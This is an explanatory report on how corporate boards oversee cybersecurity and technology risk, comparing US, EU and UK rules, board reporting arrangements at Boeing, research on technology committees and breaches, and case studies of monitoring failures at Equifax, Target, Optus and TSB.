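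The missing authentication was easy to check, because anyone with access to the settings could have seen where a password alone was enough to log in. But the regulator investigated after the incidents, and three annual certifications had passed by the time it penalised the company. A false claim that a monitor works would be harder to catch, since the monitor's settings might look correct even if it detected nothing.

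The regulation appears not to have changed in 2026. The last requirements of the 2023 amendment took effect in November 2025. They cover multi-factor authentication for all access and an inventory of the company's systems, according to ComplianceForge. The certification due in April 2027 will therefore be the first to cover a full year under the complete rules.

### Approval, training and testing in the European Union

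The European Union assigns more of the work to directors. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Under Article 5, a firm's management body, usually its board, is ultimately responsible for managing information and communication technology risk. It must approve the firm's strategy for withstanding technology failures and attacks, including how much risk the firm will tolerate. It must also approve continuity plans, internal technology audit plans and the security budget. Directors must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training.

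DORA has the most detailed testing duties of the rules described here. All but the smallest firms must test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent, though they may be employees. Firms that regulators select must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, which is a simulated attack on live systems that copies the methods of real attackers.

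Article 10 deals specifically with monitoring, and requires firms to have mechanisms that detect unusual activity promptly and to test them regularly. This comes closest to requiring verification as auditors would understand it, because owning detection software is not enough to comply. But the article doesn't set a maximum miss rate or specify how realistic the tests must be, so a firm could test its software with attacks that are easy to detect.

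Under Article 13, senior technology staff must also report to the board at least yearly on lessons from threat-led tests and real incidents, with recommendations. Directors who read these reports carefully would know what happened when somebody attacked the company's systems under controlled conditions, which SolarWinds's directors did not know.

The EU's NIS2 directive applies to a much wider range of organisations, including energy suppliers, hospitals, water companies and many manufacturers. Under Article 20, management bodies must approve the organisation's security measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Members of these bodies must take training, and EU countries must make it possible to hold the bodies liable if the organisation breaks the rules on security measures. For the most important organisations, authorities can, as a last resort, seek to bar the chief executive temporarily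 from managerial functions.

Personal liability gives directors a reason to pay attention, but Article 20 does not require them to obtain evidence that the security measures work. Article 21 instead requires organisations to have policies for assessing how effective their security is. It does not prescribe a particular test, so the quality of the evidence depends on national rules and on the organisation itself.

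The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by October 2024, and many were late. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 member states that they had not reported full adoption. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025, and France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain had not completed theirs by the start of 2026. A company operating across Europe may therefore have directors with enforceable duties in one country while the equivalent law is still before parliament in another. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to simplify parts of the directive.

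### Declaring controls effective in the United Kingdom

The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to companies in the main category of London listings. These companies must follow its detailed provisions or explain why they have not. Under Provision 29, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the board should review the company's risk management and internal controls at least annually. In the annual report, the board should describe how it did this, declare whether the material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not.

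Material controls can cover more than finance. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, suggests that boards consider controls over cybersecurity, data protection and new technologies such as AI. Each board decides which of its controls are material. If a board does not include security monitoring, its declaration does not cover whether that monitoring works.

Unlike the SEC's Item 106, Provision 29 calls for the board to publish a conclusion about effectiveness, which gives directors a good reason to ask managers for evidence. But the provision does not require an outside auditor to check the declaration, and the declaration covers only a single date. A monitor that was down from February to November but running again by 31 December might count as effective at the year-end, although an auditor testing operating effectiveness over the whole year would find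 that it was not. Companies with calendar financial years will publish their first declarations in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how boards will reach them.

The UK government also published a voluntary Cyber Governance Code of Practice in April 2025, written for directors of medium and large organisations. It covers risk management, strategy, people, incident planning, and assurance and oversight. It advises boards to receive formal reports at least quarterly, agree on measures and acceptable limits for each, take training, and ensure that the organisation rehearses its incident plan at least once a year. A rehearsal can reveal problems with escalation, such as wrong numbers on a phone list, but it usually begins with the announcement of an attack, so it doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed one.

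In November 2025, the UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen existing security rules for essential services. The House of Commons debated its principles in January 2026. As introduced, the Bill would extend regulation to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. Regulated organisations would have to give an initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bill as introduced did not place a duty on directors like the one in Article 20 of NIS2.

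### The "Govern" function in NIST's framework

Many companies organise their security around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Version 2.0, published in 2024, groups the results a company should aim for under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern, which is new as a separate function, covers setting the company's strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk, communicating them and monitoring the results. It also makes leaders responsible and accountable for the risk.

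The part of Govern most relevant to boards is "Oversight", under which leaders review how well the company is managing its risk and adjust the strategy. A company using the framework typically writes one profile of the results it achieves now and another of the results it wants, then plans how to close the gap. A board can use the two profiles to ask which gaps remain and why.

NIST does not certify companies or check their profiles. Its framework still gave SolarWinds's internal auditors a standard to measure the company against, so it would have been useful to the directors if they had seen the audits. The SEC considered requiring companies to disclose whether they use the framework but decided against it.

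### Do the rules only produce paperwork?

Companies often object that cybersecurity rules take time away from security. SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from five banking and securities trade groups, urges the SEC to repeal both Item 106 and Item 1.05. According to the letter, Item 106 encourages companies to recite their frameworks, committees and processes, and these descriptions have become so similar that investors learn little from them. Companies may also be copying the processes that others disclose, whether or not those processes suit them. Smaller firms find compliance harder because they have fewer people to do it.

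SIFMA also argues that the disclosures help attackers. For example, a criminal who learns which officer handles a particular security process could impersonate that person in an email. This argument partly conflicts with the complaint that the disclosures are generic, because the more alike companies' descriptions become, the less an attacker learns about any one company. Both could still be true of different sentences in the same filing.

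The SEC answered earlier versions of these objections when it adopted the rules. It said their purpose was to inform investors, "not to influence whether and how companies manage their cybersecurity risk". It removed proposed requirements to describe prevention and detection activities and recovery plans. It also replaced "policies and procedures" with the broader word "processes" to keep out details that attackers could use. The SEC wanted disclosures that investors could easily find and compare.

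This is a reasonable defence of Item 106 as a disclosure rule, but it means accepting that the rule was never meant to make companies safer. Comparability also doesn't help investors much if every company describes a committee and a quarterly report. Investors would learn more if companies disclosed whether an independent tester had tried to get past their monitoring and what happened, but the SEC chose not to require disclosure of independent assessments. It had some reason for caution, because publishing a recent failure could invite an attack before the company had fixed the problem.

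A better answer to the paperwork objection is to require tests and let regulators see the results in confidence, as DORA does. SIFMA notes that banks already report confidentially to supervisors, which makes public disclosure less necessary for them. This argument is weaker for a listed software company such as SolarWinds, which has no equivalent supervisor. The industry also hasn't consistently preferred checks to documents. In 2023, SIFMA was one of the two groups that opposed New York's plan for annual external audits.

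### The rules compared

The table groups the main requirements of each rule. "Disclose" includes confidential reports to regulators as well as public statements, and "certify" includes a board's own declaration.

| Rule | Disclose | Approve | Train | Certify | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC Item 106 and Item 1.05 | Board oversight yearly; material incidents within four business days | No | No | No separate certification | No |
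| New York Part 500 | Incidents to the regulator | Security policy, by the board or a senior officer | Directors need sufficient understanding; advisers allowed | Yearly, by the top executive and the CISO | Yearly penetration test; independent audits at the largest firms |
| EU DORA | Major incidents to the regulator | Strategy, continuity plans, audit plans and budget | Regular training for directors | No | Yearly tests of critical systems; regular tests of detection; threat-led tests at selected firms |
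| EU NIS2 | Significant incidents to the authorities | Security measures | Training for directors | No | Effectiveness assessed, but no set test |
| UK Provision 29 (comply or explain) | How the board reviewed controls, and any that were not effective | No | No | Board declares whether material controls were effective | Yearly review; the board chooses the method |
| UK Cyber Governance Code (voluntary) | No | Level of acceptable risk | Training for directors | No | Yearly rehearsal of the incident plan |
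| NIST Framework 2.0 (voluntary) | No | Strategy and policy | Training for staff, including specialised roles | No | Review of performance; no set test |

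## How a board sets up reporting on technology risk

Most of these rules require boards to oversee technology risk but leave directors to work out how. The directors have to make a committee responsible, state how much risk the company will accept, and choose what to measure. They also have to decide who reports and how often, set rules for emergencies, and track each problem until someone has fixed it.

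Companies rarely publish the details of their board reporting systems. Boeing's became public because shareholders obtained the board's papers and sued. Few Delaware rulings describe adequate oversight of a mission-critical risk in as much detail as the one that dismissed this suit, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). A board needs much the same arrangements to oversee cybersecurity as it does for aircraft safety.

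### Boeing after the 2021 settlement

Under its settlement with shareholders, Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors to oversee product safety from design to maintenance. It also separated the jobs of chief executive and chair, and promised to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety. A new internal safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and the committee.

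The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks, although some of those meetings followed the door plug accident. Zurn lists four kinds of report that it received:

| Report | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Risk register | Measurements of safety and quality risks, such as debris left in aircraft, and progress in reducing them |
| In-service safety | Recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft, their causes and the company's response |
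| Safety system implementation | Progress in building the safety management system, including Speak Up, a channel for employees' safety concerns |
| Special attention | Other matters the committee needed to consider, such as how much work staff had to redo |

The full board heard from the chief aerospace safety officer twice a year. The audit committee monitored legal compliance and received a yearly report on it.

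The door plug still came off in January 2024. Nobody on the job on the day of the repair had experience opening or closing door plugs, and nobody inspected the work afterwards. By early March, an FAA audit had identified 97 alleged violations, including quality-control failures at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Managers may already have told the committee about some of these, but the committee's reports had not prevented them.

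### Choosing a committee

A committee's charter, which sets out its duties, should name technology risk explicitly and cover outages as well as attacks. It should also state how often the committee reports to the full board, so that directors don't go without reports, as SolarWinds's directors did.

Many boards choose the audit committee to oversee technology risk. For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, including 16 who sat on audit committees, as well as 11 executives in charge of security and seven consultants. They found participants through referrals, so the sample does not represent companies in general. Audit committees are used to asking for evidence and already work with auditors, but their members are mostly financial experts with a lot of other work. One director with a security background said that members spend 90% of their time worrying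 about the numbers.

A risk committee can compare technology risk with the company's other risks and decide where money would do the most good. But its members then have to divide their attention between security and problems such as bad loans or lawsuits, which directors usually understand better.

A dedicated technology committee has more time for the subject and often more expertise. Price and Lankton (2017) examined such committees at 23 Fortune 500 companies and found that all but one had a member with IT expertise. Most met more often than their charters required, but the charters did not define the committees' duties consistently. Harrast and Swaney (2019) estimated in *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?* that only about 10% of public companies had one. A technology committee may also be responsible for promoting new systems, which could make it less sceptical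 about their risks.

A company that could not survive the failure of its systems probably needs a dedicated committee. At other companies, an audit committee may be enough if it reserves time for technology at each meeting and has access to someone who understands it.

### Stating how much risk is acceptable

Many companies say they have a "low appetite" for cybersecurity risk, which is too vague for a board to tell whether an event has exceeded it. A bank's board could instead decide that customers must never lose access to their accounts for more than four hours, or that the security team must discover any intruder in the payment system within a day. If managers can't meet a limit, they have to tell the board, which can pay for improvements or knowingly accept more risk.

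Boeing had an internal limit for debris in aircraft, and managers told the board when levels exceeded it. Production targets involved more judgement. In December 2022, managers rated staffing, quality, suppliers and factory conditions as yellow or red risks to planned 737 MAX output. They postponed the target of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. In April 2023, they told the board that the plan was "proceeding with manageable risk".

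Zurn treated these delays as a sign that the board had set its targets in good faith. The delays also suggest that the ratings influenced decisions. But directors can't tell from a colour how bad things must get before production slows down. A limit agreed in advance, such as a maximum number of missing records per aircraft, would make it harder for managers under pressure to decide that the risk was still manageable.

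### Indicators and thresholds

An indicator is a measurement that managers regularly report to the board, and its threshold is the value at which somebody has to act. Directors should agree on the threshold and the action before they see any results, because a bad result is easier to explain away if they haven't. They should also ask how managers calculate the indicator, since even a correct figure can mislead.

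Suppose a company has 40 computer systems, and the board wants to know how much of their activity the security team can see. On 39 systems, 99.9% of log entries reach the team. On the 40th, which processes customer payments, the connection has broken and no entries get through. The average across all 40 is still 97.4%. If the indicator turns green at 95%, the board would see green while an intruder could work in the payment system unobserved. Managers could expose the gap by reporting the lowest figure for any critical system alongside the average.

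A patching rate, the share of machines with up-to-date security fixes, can be misleading if it leaves out some machines. Suppose a company has a list of 10,000 machines and staff have patched 9,800 of them, a rate of 98%. The company also owns 1,500 unlisted machines, such as old test servers and computers from a business it bought, and only 300 of these are up to date. The true rate is about 88% (10,100 out of 11,500), and the company has 1,400 unpatched machines, seven times as many as the board thinks.

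If staff then find 500 of the unlisted machines, including 100 patched ones, the reported rate falls from 98% to 94%, even though the company is better off because it can now patch the other 400. A board that criticised managers for the fall would discourage them from looking for the remaining unlisted machines. It would do better to ask how many machines on the network are missing from the list, and to expect the patching rate to fall while staff are finding them.

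Managers may also not know about every AI tool their company uses. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of directors said their board had audited where the company uses AI. Any indicator of how safely a company uses AI will be unreliable if it covers only the tools that managers know about.

In December 2023, a month before the accident, managers told Boeing's directors that employees had raised fewer concerns through Speak Up than in 2022. The drop could have meant that the factories had become safer, or that employees had become more afraid to speak or stopped expecting anyone to act. To find out which, the committee could have compared the reports with inspectors' findings or had an outsider interview workers in confidence.

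### Who reports, how often and without whose editing

The CISO often sits one or more levels below the top executives. If the CISO's report passes through them, each can soften it, and some have reason to. For example, a head of technology whose bonus depends on launching a product may not want directors to read that it is insecure. The board can avoid this by having the CISO report to it directly. Managers can comment on the report but not change it, and the committee can regularly meet the CISO without other executives present. The CISO also needs some protection, such as a rule that the company can't dismiss them without the committee's consent.

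CISOs with a direct line to the board can still edit their own reports. They are describing their own work, and directors who know little about security may depend on them to explain which risks matter and what a good result looks like. Lowry and colleagues call this "circular governance" because the executive the board is supposed to oversee largely sets the terms of the oversight. The security experts they interviewed widely saw filtered reports as a problem, but directors without security expertise were less likely to.

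The groups also disagreed about whether expertise substantially improves directors' questions:

| Group | Yes | No | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors without security expertise | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Directors with security expertise | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Security executives and consultants | 12 | 0 | 1 |

Each group had some interest in its answer, since experts benefit if boards value expertise and the other directors would rather not think they are unqualified. The executives' view is still the most informative because they have to answer the directors' questions. They described directors asking how the company was doing, or whether an attack in the news could happen to it. Several people said expertise matters most for follow-up questions, when a director has to judge whether the answer made sense.

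At one company, a director who had worked in technology asked for an independent review of security. When the other directors asked what he was worried about, he replied that he didn't know enough to know what to worry about. The company's CISO said the review would not have happened without his request, and that it forced the security team to measure its own progress. At another company, a director who had not worked in technology met the security executives every two months to learn more. The company's head of technology described these meetings as three or four hours of training for the director.

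Few boards have cybersecurity experts. Lowry and colleagues checked the shareholder filings of 1,000 randomly selected US companies and found that fewer than 15% disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise. The American Association for Physician Leadership cites a study of 62 firms, which found that only one of the 239 directors on committees responsible for cybersecurity had formal education in the subject.

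Most directors nevertheless feel qualified to oversee cybersecurity. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' (NACD) *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), 73% of about 160 respondents agreed they understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it effectively. Only 27% thought their board would benefit from recruiting an expert, and 37% disagreed. These answers measure confidence rather than knowledge, and the interviews suggest that directors without expertise have trouble telling the two apart.

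An article in Harvard Business Review (2026) argues that boards should not focus their effort on recruiting more experts. One director it quotes, the technology specialist on several boards, admits that even he struggles to keep up with AI and cybersecurity. The other directors might also stop asking questions if the board has a single expert. But someone must be able to challenge the CISO's account. A board without an expert could hire an outside adviser who reports to the committee and does not help run the company's security.

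The boards in the interviews received the CISO's report once a year, every quarter or every two months. A yearly report is probably too infrequent to be the board's main source of information, since a monitor could be broken for most of a year before directors could ask about it. Sandlin and colleagues think even quarterly updates may be too slow for AI and suggest monthly or sometimes fortnightly reports. In the survey they cite, more than 62% of directors said their boards were setting aside time to discuss AI. Short written updates between meetings can cover routine indicators and leave the meetings for problems that need discussion.

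### Urgent escalation

Some events can't wait for the next report, so an escalation rule should define which events are urgent, who has to call whom and how quickly. It should also let the CISO contact the committee's chair directly, in case the chief executive is unavailable or part of the problem.

Boeing aimed to inform the board or its safety committee of significant incidents and regulatory actions within 24 hours of learning about them, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The committee met within a day of the door plug coming off. It met again the following week and arranged for some of its members to join an inspection of the factory on 18 January.

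This was a fast response to an accident that everyone already knew about. The 24-hour period started only when Boeing learned of an event, so the crew's unrecorded mistake at the factory could not trigger the rule.

The rule also relied on someone to judge what was significant. It covered regulatory actions, but the shareholders could point to the FAA notices about record-keeping only in the yearly compliance reports for the audit committee. Those reports did not describe what the notices were about, and the directors who knew the most about aviation sat on the safety committee. A board could reduce this risk by listing events that staff must always escalate, such as any formal notice from a safety regulator, and by requiring staff to explain what each notice is about.

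### Tracking problems until someone fixes them

For each serious problem, the board needs a record of the cause, the person responsible for fixing it, the deadline and the evidence that it is fixed. For the broken logs in the earlier example, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Problem | The payment system's logs have not reached the security team since 3 March |
| Diagnosis | A software update broke the connection, and no alarm covers missing logs |
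| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Deadline | Connection restored today; alarm for missing logs within 30 days |
| Closure | Internal auditors briefly disconnect the logs, and the security team notices within an hour |

Debevoise notes that Boeing's records of the diagnosis of a problem, who was responsible for it and how the company responded helped to show that its oversight system was working. However, directors can have thorough records even if the problem itself never improves.

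Managers can complete every task in a corrective plan without reducing the problem it was meant to fix. At Boeing, for example, managers had two corrective plans for incorrect stamping and rated the risk as moderate. They found that confusion about procedures caused much of the problem, so they introduced mandatory training and simplified the instructions, but the violation rate stayed steady.

The board should therefore close a problem only when the result has improved, even if staff have finished the planned work. Boeing's directors could have set a target for the violation rate and a date for reaching it. If managers missed the date, the committee would have had to decide whether to change the plan, spend more, slow production or accept the risk.

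### Do committees and expert directors prevent breaches?

*The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) examined breaches reported between 2005 and 2014. Companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. Relatively new committees and attacks from outside accounted for the difference, which shrank as committees became established.

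One possible explanation is that these companies were better at detecting breaches. Researchers can count only the breaches that a company has discovered and disclosed:

Reported breaches = actual breaches × (1 − miss rate) × share disclosed

Suppose company A has ten breaches and its monitors miss 70% of them, while company B has five and misses 20%. If both disclose everything they find, A reports three breaches and B reports four, so B looks worse even though it has half as many breaches as A.

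Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, Xu, Liu and Li (2023) looked at public companies that had breaches between 2010 and 2021. In their preliminary results, companies with technology committees identified breaches faster. However, the sample can include only breaches that somebody eventually discovered, so it doesn't show whether these companies also missed fewer.

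Researchers can use better detection to explain almost any result. Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied companies in the S&P 1500 from 2005 to 2013. Companies with a technology committee or a chief executive with IT expertise reported more breaches, which the researchers interpreted as better detection. Companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise reported fewer, which they interpreted as better prevention. Both interpretations could be right, but a count of reported breaches can't show whether a company had more breaches or detected more of them. *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, a later study of breaches from 2005 to 2017, instead links chief executives with IT expertise to fewer breaches.

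Another explanation for the early result is that breaches cause companies to create committees. The American Accounting Association's *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance* reports that companies with a past breach are more likely to include IT oversight in the audit committee's charter. This explanation would also account for why Higgs and colleagues found the association mainly for new committees. If committees only improved detection, the association should last, unless prevention improved enough to cancel it out.

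Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, used a much larger sample of 70,606 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 2004 to 2021, with 1,080 breaches. In a simple comparison, most kinds of committee and expertise were again associated with more breaches. Frank then compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as being an attractive target. Here, cybersecurity committees were associated with significantly fewer breaches.

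This is better evidence that committees help, but it has its own bias. If a company creates a committee because of a breach, the years before the committee include a breach. The years afterwards will usually look better even if the committee does nothing, because breaches are rare.

Recent work on directors' expertise has a similar weakness. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, an unsigned working paper, covers 22,106 company-years from 2010 to 2021 and 428 attacks. It measures expertise as the share of directors with an IT-related degree. This share had no significant association with the total number of breaches or with attacks using malicious software. But an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ, went with fewer attacks of three kinds:

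- 6% fewer phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing information;
- 5.5% fewer attacks that exploited incorrect security settings;
- 7.5% fewer cases of unauthorised access.

These effects are larger than they look, because one standard deviation was only one percentage point, or a tenth of a director on a board of ten. Taken literally, the results imply that having one director with an IT degree would be associated with about 60% fewer phishing attacks, which is hard to believe.

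Such directors also made up 0.1% of the average board, so with boards of about ten, only around 220 of the 22,106 company-years would have included one. At the sample's average rate of 0.3% a year, those 220 would have had less than one phishing attack on average, even if the directors had no effect. The working paper gives higher shares for some industries, but even three times as many company-years would have had only about two attacks. It tests its results in several ways, including using directors' expertise in earlier years to predict later attacks. These tests help with the question of whether the expertise or the attacks came first, but they can't make up for having so few companies with such directors.

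Nearly all this evidence also predates the SEC's 2023 incident rules, which changed what companies report. A better study would run the same harmless attacks at many companies and compare how many each detected. Researchers would then know how many attacks there were to find, which they can't learn from a company's own reports.

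## How monitoring fails without anyone noticing

When a company's monitoring misses an event, someone usually finds out later, often after customers have been harmed. Investigators have described four such failures in enough detail to show which step between the event and the board failed. The table gives each company's detection lag, the time it took the company to discover the event.

| Type of failure | What broke | Case | Detection lag | Who discovered it |
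| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dead sensor | A device stopped inspecting traffic | Equifax, 2017 | About 76 days | A network administrator |
| Alert without response | Staff did not act on warnings | Target, 2013 | 30 days | The US Department of Justice |
| Blind spot | No alarm covered failed emergency calls | Optus, 2025 | About 13 hours | Customers |
| Unchallenged assurance | Directors accepted a supplier's word | TSB, 2018 | Hours for the outage, about six months for the flawed plan | Customers |

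### Dead sensor: Equifax

Equifax collects credit records on most American adults. On 13 May 2017, attackers broke into a website where consumers could dispute errors in those records. They found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords that opened 48 unrelated databases, and sent them about 9,000 queries. According to a staff report from the House Oversight Committee (2018), 265 of those queries returned personal data. The breach affected about 148 million people.

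Equifax had a device to catch this kind of theft by inspecting network traffic for signs of an attack. The attackers' traffic was encrypted, and the device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential with an expiry date, to read it. The certificate had expired. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the office that audits the US government for Congress, explains that encrypted traffic then passed through uninspected. The website kept working, so nobody had a reason to complain. If the device had blocked the traffic instead, the website would have gone down and staff would probably have replaced the certificate within hours.

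The two accounts disagree about how long the device ran with an expired certificate. The House committee says 19 months, while GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. Part of the difference is that the committee counts up to the repair in July and GAO only up to the start of the attack in May, but adding the length of the attack to GAO's figure still gives only about 12 and a half months. The committee's figure is probably closer, because it relies on company documents that date the expiry to 31 January 2016, 18 months before the repair, while GAO relied on what Equifax and its consultant told it. On either account, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the attack.

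On 29 July, a network administrator doing routine checks noticed the problem and replaced the certificate. The device immediately showed signs of an intrusion. Staff took the website offline the next day, and the chief security officer told the chief executive the day after that. The chief executive later testified to Congress that the full board heard about the breach on 24 and 25 August, nearly four weeks after staff discovered it and more than three months after the attack began.

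A calendar reminder could have prevented this, because every certificate states when it expires. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018). A list of certificates sorted by expiry date would have revealed them in an afternoon, but it would have caught only expired certificates. A daily count of the encrypted traffic the device inspected would also have revealed a loose cable or a faulty update, because the count would have dropped to zero.

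Two other controls had already failed at Equifax without anyone noticing. In March, the US government warned companies about the software flaw that the attackers later used. Equifax forwarded the warning to an out-of-date mailing list, so the people responsible for fixing the website never received it. A week later, the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed it on the website. If a director had asked about the warning that month, management could have truthfully answered that staff had circulated it and run a scan.

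### Alert without response: Target

The sensors at the retailer Target worked during its 2013 breach. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff wrote the main official account, *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), before Target had finished its own investigation. The report relies on press reports and outside experts' analyses, so some details are less certain than those for Equifax.

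Attackers entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, probably with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By the end of the month, they had put software on most of the tills in Target's US stores to copy customers' card details. They then installed a second program to send the stolen data out of the company:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Around 28 November | Target's antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
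| 30 November | Attackers install the second program on the same server, and a separate detection tool raises urgent alerts |
| 2 December | The stolen data starts to leave Target's network |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update the program twice, and the tool raises more urgent alerts |
| 12 December | The US Department of Justice contacts Target |

Target's executives testified that they did not know about the breach until that contact, 12 days after the first urgent alerts. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and personal details of up to 70 million customers. Staff might have stopped the card data from leaving if they had acted on the alerts of 30 November, because the transfers had not yet begun. The tool could also have deleted the program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to.

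It isn't clear why staff did not respond. The alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", and the Senate committee suggests that staff may have taken it for a false alarm if the tool often raised them. Suppose a tool raises 300 urgent alerts a week and only one a year is a real attack. An analyst who dismisses every alert without reading it will be right about more than 99.99% of them but miss every attack. Reducing false alarms would help such a team more than adding another detection tool.

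A board could easily have received reassuring reports about Target's security. The company had firewalls, intrusion detection and antivirus software, and in September 2013 an outside assessor certified that it complied with the card industry's security standard. A count of alerts raised would have shown that the tools were working. A count of urgent alerts that had gone more than a day without a recorded decision would have been more useful. Someone from outside the security team could also have picked five recent alerts and asked what staff had done about each.

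### Blind spot: Optus

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, the Australian telecoms company Optus began a routine firewall upgrade that went wrong. For about 14 hours, most people in the affected areas who called the emergency number, Triple Zero, could not get through on Optus's network. AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage* reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the outage has been linked to two deaths.

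Optus commissioned a review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, and published it that December. She found at least ten mistakes in the upgrade. According to RNZ (2025), Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose a method that shut down equipment without redirecting the calls. Ordinary calls took another path through the network, but emergency calls did not.

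This difference hid the failure. Optus wrote in draft media statements, later released by Australia's Department of Infrastructure, that normal calls were connecting after the upgrade and that national call volumes gave no sign of a problem. The 455 calls that failed over 14 hours averaged about 33 an hour. If the network carried a million calls an hour (an invented figure), losing 33 would change the total by 0.003%. But the 455 calls were 75% of the emergency calls in the affected area, and anyone watching that percentage would have seen the problem.

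The drafts also said that no alarm had alerted Optus to the failed emergency calls. Schott found that staff had given early alerts only cursory attention and put them down to the upgrade. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned the equipment and no alarm covered the emergency calls. In that case, Optus still missed a chance to discover the failure from the alerts it did receive.

Telstra, an Optus rival that runs the national service for answering emergency calls, also missed the outage. It told a parliamentary inquiry that its dashboards had shown nothing unusual. Only 66 Optus callers reached Triple Zero through another network, and Telstra could not distinguish those extra calls, spread across two states and a territory over 14 hours, from normal variation, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

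Five customers reported the problem to Optus early on, but staff did not escalate their reports, and the company took about 13 hours to learn what was happening. At 2:52 that afternoon, Optus told the government that service was back to normal and gave its first estimate, that ten calls might have been affected, according to an email from the Department of Infrastructure (2025). The true number was about 45 times higher, and Optus did not know the full scale until around midnight. A director who received the afternoon's figure would have thought the incident was minor.

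Optus could easily have arranged a few test calls to the emergency number from the affected area straight after the upgrade. If these had failed at the same rate as real ones, one call would have had a 75% chance of exposing the fault, and three calls a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³). Optus's checks of ordinary calls could not expose the fault because those calls took a different path.

Optus's chairman said staff could face financial penalties or lose their jobs, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Penalties may make staff follow procedures more carefully, but could also make them slower to report their own mistakes.

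### Assurance accepted without challenge: TSB

Over a weekend in April 2018, the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from systems it rented from its former owner, Lloyds, to a new computer platform. SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, built the platform and was to run it. When the platform opened, many customers could not reach their accounts. TSB did not return to normal service until December.

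TSB's board hired the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate, and published the firm's report in November 2019. Before the move, the directors were told that SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready to run the platform. The parts of this confirmation about its subcontractors' readiness described what SABIS expected to happen and gave no evidence that it had happened. The directors did not ask for that evidence.

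TSB's board also did not press managers on the timetable. TSB had planned to move in November 2017, but that autumn managers proposed a delay of about four months. Some parts of the project were up to seven months behind, so even a director with no technical knowledge could have asked why four months would be enough. Slaughter and May concluded that the board should have asked this.

TSB's platform ran in two data centres, but the tests of its performance under heavy use covered only one. The directors could have asked managers for a one-page list that gave, for each claim in SABIS's confirmation, the test behind it, its date, its result and the data centre it covered. Gaps in the list would have shown them what nobody had tested. Preparing it would have taken managers a few days, a small effort compared with the £48.65 million that two UK regulators fined TSB in 2022.

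One of those regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised SABIS properly. The directors' reliance on him and on SABIS did not help the customers, though it might have protected the directors in a Delaware court.

### How often outsiders find the intrusion first

Target is a common case in this respect. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for clients and publishes an annual report called *M-Trends*. The 2025 edition, which covers investigations in 2024, reports that 57% of the organisations first learned of an intrusion from someone outside, such as the police, a security company or the attackers themselves. The median detection lag was 11 days, but it varied with who raised the alarm:

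| Who told the organisation | Median detection lag in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Its own staff or tools | 10 days |
| The attackers, usually with a ransom demand | 5 days |
| Another outsider | 26 days |

In 2011, the median time from break-in to discovery was 416 days. It has fallen since then, partly because companies have become better at detecting intruders and partly because more attackers use ransomware and have to announce themselves to get paid. A company that receives a ransom note five days after a break-in has a short discovery time even if its monitoring detected nothing.

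Mandiant can also measure the lag only for intrusions that someone eventually discovers. Suppose a company suffers five intrusions and finds them after 3, 5, 10, 30 and 200 days, a median lag of 10 days. If its monitoring were worse and never found the 200-day intrusion, the median would fall to 7.5 days. A board that sees only this figure would think detection had improved, so it also needs an estimate of the share of intrusions that go undetected.

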